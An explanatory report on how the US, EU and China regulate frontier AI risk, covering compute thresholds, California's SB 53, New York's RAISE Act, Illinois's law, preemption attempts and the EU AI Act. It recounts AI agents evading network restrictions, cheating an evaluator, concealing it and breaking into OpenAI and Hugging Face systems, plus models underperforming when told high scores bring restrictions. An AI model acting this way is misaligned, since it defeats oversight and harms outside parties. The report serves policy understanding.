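# How governments respond to advanced AI risk, and what limits the effect

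## What can a government do about advanced AI risk?

Advanced AI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. These systems are general-purpose. A single model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data, can write software, answer questions in biology and, once a company connects it to other programs, carry out long tasks by itself. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the leading models. Since world leaders first met on the subject at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, governments have passed laws, collected promises from companies and paid for research and testing. The United States, the European Union and China have combined these tools very differently. Judging how far any combination has lowered the risk is harder than counting the measures each government has adopted.

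The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a government can lower risk by reducing either one. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients during a computer outage lowers the risk from cyberattacks by making them less harmful, without any change to AI models.

### The kinds of risk

The most familiar kind of risk is misuse, where a person uses a model to do deliberate harm. The report's chair gave an example in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. In late 2025, a group allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code, a programming tool from the US company Anthropic, in cyberattacks. Regulators cannot simply forbid the underlying skill, because defenders need it too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts under the United Nations, describes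 a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Engineers can use such a discovery to repair the flaw, but criminals can also use it to attack machines before the repair.

The simplest example of a biological attack using AI is still hypothetical. Someone without laboratory training uses a model as a tutor and produces a pathogen they could not have produced alone. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models could give this kind of help. It is hard to say how much of a barrier the physical difficulty of the work would still be for a novice.

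*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses the term "loss of control" for cases where an AI system is acting by itself and people have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. The incident behind this definition took place between May and July 2026, when AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) were going through cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. The agents got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no human directed the individual steps.

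Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People did stop the agents, so under this definition the events of that summer were a warning and not an instance. A government that waits for a clear case before acting will, by definition, have great trouble doing anything about it.

The remaining kind of risk is failure in a critical system that a society depends on for power, money, transport or care. Suppose a grid operator lets an AI agent balance supply and demand, and the agent misreads a faulty sensor and blacks out a city. Nobody has attacked the grid, and the agent isn't pursuing a goal of its own. In a small real case, machine translation of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticide".

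Mistakes like these tend to become rarer as systems improve. But a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may become more dangerous as it improves, because it plans better. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's brief at length on this point. A rule that rewards greater capability could therefore reduce failures in critical systems while increasing the danger of losing control.

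### Frontier models, compute, weights and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 in China, and 13 in the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of these models. The US and Chinese governments can therefore regulate most frontier developers as domestic companies, while the European Union mostly has to regulate them as sellers in its market.

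The phrase "at a given time" is a problem for anyone drafting a law, because the frontier moves every few months and a model that has fallen behind it is no less dangerous than it was. Legislators want a fixed threshold, and several have based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for each parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need roughly

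6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get more of their improvement from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer when it answers. Developers can also train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. As a result, two models on the same side of a compute threshold may differ a good deal in what they can do.

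Developers also differ in whether they release a model's parameters, also called weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall the files, and users can remove the safeguards.

Open-weight models have benefits, some of them for security. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the July break-in after more tightly restricted US models proved less useful, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. But a regulator has to impose most of its requirements on the developer of an open-weight model before the model is released.

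Model evaluation means systematic testing of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how easily people can get round its safeguards. CyberGym, for example, gives an AI agent 1,507 tasks, each of which is to reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. The best models of 2026 succeeded in 83.1% of them, up from 22.6% a year earlier. A high score is fairly good evidence of a dangerous ability, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Another limit is that developers design most of the tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

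### Rules, promises and money

A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with orders or penalties. In the simplest economic account, the rule deters a company only if the expected penalty is greater than what the company would gain by breaking it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority detects and proves the breach. A $10 million fine with a one-in-five chance of being imposed is an expected penalty of $2 million, which would not deter a company that expects to earn $50 million by releasing a model a month early.

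This arithmetic simplifies how companies behave. An order to withdraw a product can hurt a company far more than a fine, and many firms obey the law because their lawyers tell them to. The arithmetic still shows why the means of detection matter as much as the size of the fine. But it leaves out a separate danger, that the legislature requires the wrong conduct and companies comply.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce as such. At the end of September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed one at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Two pressures are supposed to make companies keep such promises. Customers, staff and investors may punish a company that breaks its word, provided they can find out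 and care enough to act. A company may also keep a mild promise to avoid a harsh statute, but this pressure fades if legislators are plainly unable or unwilling to pass one.

Voluntary commitments have the advantage that companies can agree to them in weeks and revise them as the technology changes. Practices that work can later become law. Most large developers now publish a safety framework, which is a written plan for finding, assessing and reducing severe risks from their models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of that practice into legal requirements.

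Public money works differently because it doesn't force anyone to do anything. A government can pay for research, or for the engineers, secure computers and safety institute needed for testing. A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models or develops ways to test them. A government can also pay for faster development, which may raise the risk by leaving less time for safeguards, or lower it if the money goes to a more careful developer or to defensive tools. Total government spending on AI is therefore a poor measure of its effect on safety. Spending on testers also supports the other tools, which depend on technical staff. Most governments in advanced economies lack the staff to keep up with the technology, and without them an authority has a small *p* however large its *F*.

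### From a warning to a lower risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some are not measured at all, and others are measured only by their inputs. At least six steps separate a warning from a reduction in risk, and the early steps are much easier to observe.

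| Step | What has to happen | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Officials believe the warning | Agencies state the risk as their own view |
| Agenda | The subject wins time against other business | A hearing, a draft bill, a budget request |
| Adoption | A law passes, companies sign, or money becomes available | The text and its date |
| Execution | Somebody carries the measure out | Staff, guidance, inspections, grants paid |
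| Conduct | Companies do what they would not otherwise have done | A delayed release, a new safeguard |
| Effect | Harm becomes less likely or less severe | Fewer or smaller incidents than without the measure |

A measure can succeed at almost every step and still fail, as in this invented case. The security service of a mid-sized country warns that AI models could help criminals shut down waterworks. The cabinet believes the warning, and within a year parliament passes a law requiring any company that offers a frontier model in the country to test it for this ability and fix any problems it finds, or pay a fine. The regulator hires thirty good engineers. All six companies in the market run the tests and add filters that block requests about attacking waterworks.

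So far everything has worked. Then a gang downloads an open-weight model from a seventh company, which has no office in the country, strips out its safeguards, and attacks a waterworks whose control computer still has its factory password. Every report to parliament has shown full compliance, but the risk has hardly fallen. Paying someone to change the passwords might have reduced it more. The chain would have broken sooner if parliament had given the regulator no money for engineers, because nobody there could have judged the test results the companies filed.

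A measure can be likely to succeed at each step and still be likely to fail overall. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of success, given that the previous one succeeded, the chance of completing them all would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This figure is only an illustration, because real measures can partly succeed, but it is a reason not to count a new law as a reduction in risk.

The steps do not always come in order, because companies can change their conduct in anticipation of a rule. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator was finishing its rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect in August, according to The Standard.

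### Who decides

In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction and state bodies turn it into rules. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng described the result as layers that run from binding regulation to voluntary standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of the binding regulations. A standards committee works out the technical detail, and provinces try out policies that the central government may later adopt. The national legislature could pass a general AI law, but a senior official there suggested a preference for using existing regulations and local trials first. In May 2026 the CAC issued a policy on AI agents jointly with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry.

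The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must both approve a proposal before it becomes law. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI.

The US federal government has no equivalent of either arrangement, because Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). That leaves federal policy largely to the president. In October 2026 Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordination, not regulation, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due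 within 120 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests models only with their developers' agreement. States, including California, have made their own laws. Congress could override them by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is called preemption.

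## What does US law require of frontier developers?

The only binding US rules written specifically for frontier developers are three state laws, passed by California, New York and Illinois. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026, although it has passed narrower laws that touch on AI, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025. That law makes online platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. General laws on fraud and unfair business practices also apply to AI companies.

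The three state laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents. None requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The federal government briefly required frontier developers to report to it. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order covering any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department how they were protecting the training process and the weights, and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

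Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including a power to collect information from companies. Critics objected that Congress had never meant the law to regulate software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Trump could end the reporting duty on his own because Congress had never written it into law. All three states later adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶.

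### Who the state laws cover

The first of the state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported.

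The core definitions are nearly identical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later refinement as well as the original training run. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would need more than three times as much computing to qualify. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

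Most of the duties fall only on large developers. The revenue test spares small firms, but it also leaves out a laboratory with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell. That laboratory would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. If it didn't, the attorney general could not impose the main fines in any of the three laws, because those fines apply only to large developers. New York's original bill used computing cost instead of revenue as its test. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

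The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The thresholds are high enough that if an AI agent attacked a chain of hospitals by itself, injured 40 patients and caused $900 million in damage, the incident would meet neither of them.

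### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. They include how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if they could, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must also explain how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

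A frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes, so an attorney general can enforce what was a voluntary commitment. But the laws set no minimum for how strict the framework must be. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may publish the report when they release the model, which gives officials no time to react beforehand. They may also redact trade secrets and security-related material, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

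The California and New York laws cover unreleased models less thoroughly. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York the state office must agree to the change.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

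- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

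California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe one has happened. If lives are in imminent danger, all three states require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports stay confidential, and the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
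|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

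The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on each state's general whistleblower law. Large developers in both states must offer a way to raise concerns anonymously and give the employee who raised them monthly updates on any investigation. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

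Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

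An audit like this could catch a company that promises a test and never runs it. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its framework, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework can pass the audit.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A business with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A serious failure could involve several violations, but even then the fines would rarely exceed the money at stake in a major release.

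### No power to block a release

New York and Illinois come closest to licensing frontier developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the programme's costs. But the two laws list only names, addresses, owners and contacts as the statement's contents. Neither law lets the responsible office reject a statement because the model is dangerous, and the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees.

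The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act dropped this ban, but it lets the new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, consider additional reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. This is arguably a reasonable way to start, because there is no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model should be, and legislators who fixed one in law could easily choose badly. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and help officials learn which practices work.

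But a company could comply with these laws and still release a dangerous model. Suppose its framework lets senior executives approve a model with serious biological abilities if they think the benefits outweigh the risks. The executives approve one, and the company publishes an honest summary of its tests. An official alarmed by the summary has no power under these laws to stop the release.

### The first tests of SB 53

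In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation of a breach of SB 53. It said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research, and the group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work by itself for long periods. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous. No fine had been publicly reported by early December.

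A dispute like this is hard to settle from outside, and it shows a weakness in enforcing promises that companies write themselves. The attorney general can check precise promises more easily than vague ones, so a developer that writes vaguely has more room to argue that it complied.

The bigger test came in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law's definition helps explain why. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The clause about models that deceive their developers seems to fit better, since the agents had tried to hide their cheating, but it also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. New York and Illinois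 use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have solved the problem.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, but it now wants the law expanded. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August the company asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The July break-in fits that description fairly well. By the start of October, Newsom had ordered faster work on AI oversight, including research into a "kill switch" for AI agents, and had signed two bills on safeguards for AI systems, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

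California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, using laws older than SB 53. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

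Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its safety and reporting rules, so the older laws could have a much larger effect. They also cover conduct that legislators did not foresee when they wrote SB 53. But courts apply these broad standards after something has gone wrong, and a term like "nuisance" gives a developer little guidance beforehand on how securely to isolate a test.

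### The attempts at preemption

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to override them. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove it.

The opposition was less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it, after a compromise with Blackburn had collapsed. The moratorium would also have reached state laws on many other subjects, such as child safety, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of rules for frontier models. Later that year, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They dropped the idea in December after members of both parties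 opposed it.

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the plan depended on court victories and financial pressure.

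By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had objected to a related attempt by the Federal Communications Commission. States also kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

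Members of Congress also proposed narrower forms of preemption. Blackburn released a draft in March 2026 that would override state laws only where they conflicted with its own provisions, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Two days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models.

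This draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. In return, large frontier developers would face federal rules that were in some ways tougher than the state ones. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Every six months, licensed independent auditors with full access to company records, staff and systems would check whether companies were following their safety plans.

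Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day breach could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted it as a single violation. The audit and transparency duties and the limit on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Developing a model may also be hard to separate from using it. For example, a duty to assess a model's risks before release could plausibly count as a rule about either.

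The draft would have needed to pass through as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors divided it. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. Eleven other bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the safety rules in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

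In November Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

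### One national rule or several state rules?

The usual case for a national rule is that companies cannot easily comply with a different law in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Skadden, a firm that advises businesses, describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. A frontier developer trains a model once and offers it nationwide, so in practice it may have to follow the strictest state's law everywhere. This raises a question of democratic legitimacy, because voters in Texas have no say over a California statute that shapes the products they use. The federal government can also draw on classified intelligence about cyber and biological threats, which a state emergency office normally cannot.

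State requirements for frontier developers are still quite uniform, though. The three laws share most of their definitions and much of their wording. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that they already amount to a de facto national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer can hardly avoid them.

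Each of these state laws also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, although Illinois will do so only if the federal rules include independent audits. Congress could therefore spare companies some duplicate reports without preempting state law.

The worry about a patchwork of state laws is more convincing as a prediction than as a description of current law. Illinois has already added audits, New York's office can consider new reporting duties, and California is under pressure to extend its law to models in training. If a dozen more states each add a requirement, safety staff could lose testing time to compliance.

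Supporters of state rules answer that states have acted while Congress has not. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, he said many in Washington were captive to interests that profit from having no regulation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. States could then not respond to a new danger, even if Congress was deadlocked. The July break-in, which happened within weeks of the draft's release, shows how quickly a law can need changes.

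OpenAI favours something in between, which it calls "reverse federalism": states pass compatible laws first, and Congress later turns them into a national standard. This has worked reasonably well so far, but it depends on states continuing to copy one another. It also gives the first state a lot of influence over the rest. When California defined a critical safety incident too narrowly to cover the July break-in, New York and Illinois passed laws with the same gap.

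Trahan's rewrite would meet Carson's objection by making the federal law a minimum. States could go further, but companies would lose much of the uniformity that made preemption attractive to them. Deciding which of two laws is less strict could also be difficult. California's deadline for reporting an incident is five times as long as New York's, but California protects whistleblowers and New York's act does not. Unless Congress specified how to compare such laws, judges would probably have to decide.

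## What does EU law require of frontier developers?

EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that fails to do so, or take its model off the European market. The American state laws on frontier models give no official the power to withdraw a model.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are one chapter of the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states, and developers of these models deal mainly with one authority, the Commission's AI Office. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI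 models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on time.

### Duties on every general-purpose model

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company does this when it first offers the model in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The FAQ says that using a model only within the company can also count, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

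As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is 300 times the threshold. The test is only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

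The Commission publishes the Act article by article. *Article 53* gives the developers of all these models four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- tell companies that build products on the model enough about what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
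- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data.

Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties if they also publish how the model is built and used. The exemption does not cover the most capable models.

A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts thousands of businesses that adapt models for their own customers. But removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less compute than that, so a company that did it would normally be exempt too.

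The four duties mostly produce documents. These documents still have some safety value, because the AI Office can ask for test results that the public never sees, and a company building hospital software needs to know where the underlying model fails.

### Models with systemic risk

The duties aimed directly at large-scale harm apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities.

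That threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois, and the Act has no revenue test. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore have all the duties as soon as it offered such a model in the EU.

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the Act allows for corrections. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it is just as capable as those above it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and more developers may try this as those models improve. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July 2026.

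A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission. The panel can send a "qualified alert" about a model it considers dangerous, and the Commission can then designate the model. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can use the notification to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Making this argument does not delay the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end if the Commission accepts the argument.

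The extra duties are in Article 55. As the European Commission summarises them, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model and not only from selling or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
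- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against theft and other attacks.

The duty to reduce risks is the biggest difference from the American laws. A developer in California breaks SB 53 if it departs from its own safety framework, while a developer in the EU could follow its framework and still break the law if the framework left a serious risk in place. But Article 55 does not specify how much reduction is enough.

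### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, goes through the Code's measures one by one.

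A company that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework. The framework must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the company's models have not reached, and forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. For each model, the company then identifies possible risks, works out scenarios in which they could cause harm, and tests the model. It must leave a margin for error when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the tests may have missed an ability or users may get around a safeguard.

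If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot go ahead. It must add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or withdraw it, and then reassess the risk. Before release, it must also send the AI Office a "Model Report" that explains what it tested, what it found and how outside evaluators were involved.

A developer's obligations continue after release. It must give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced model versions, including ones with very few safeguards. It may not take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow basic rules, such as not disrupting the service. It has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure.

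Signatories still set their own limit for acceptable risk, as developers do in California. But under the Code they also send their complete, unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. The Office has legal powers and can object if the limit seems too lenient to satisfy Article 55.

Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it has met its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. A signatory can point to the Code, while a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it has found "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Neither route gives a company the formal presumption of compliance that the Act gives to those that follow an official European standard. If a signatory breaks a commitment in the Code, the Commission can fine it for doing so only if it shows that the company also breached the Act. The Commission must take commitments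 in the Code into account when it sets the amount.

According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's X, whose AI business is xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Meta has the same duties as Google but has to explain more about how it meets them, and the AI Office has to assess a method of compliance that perhaps no other company uses.

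### An example

Suppose an American company that has signed the Code plans to train the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and sell it in Europe. Training will take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model will cross the European threshold a third of the way through.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Settles the training plan, and so knows the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP |
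| 15 March | Notifies the Commission, on the last permitted day |
| 12 April | Completes its safety framework, within four weeks of the notification |
| 19 April | Gives the AI Office the full framework, within five business days |
| July | Finds in testing that the model gives novices too much help with a biological weapon, adds filters and tests again |
| 31 August | Sends the Model Report |
| 1 September | Releases the model in the EU |
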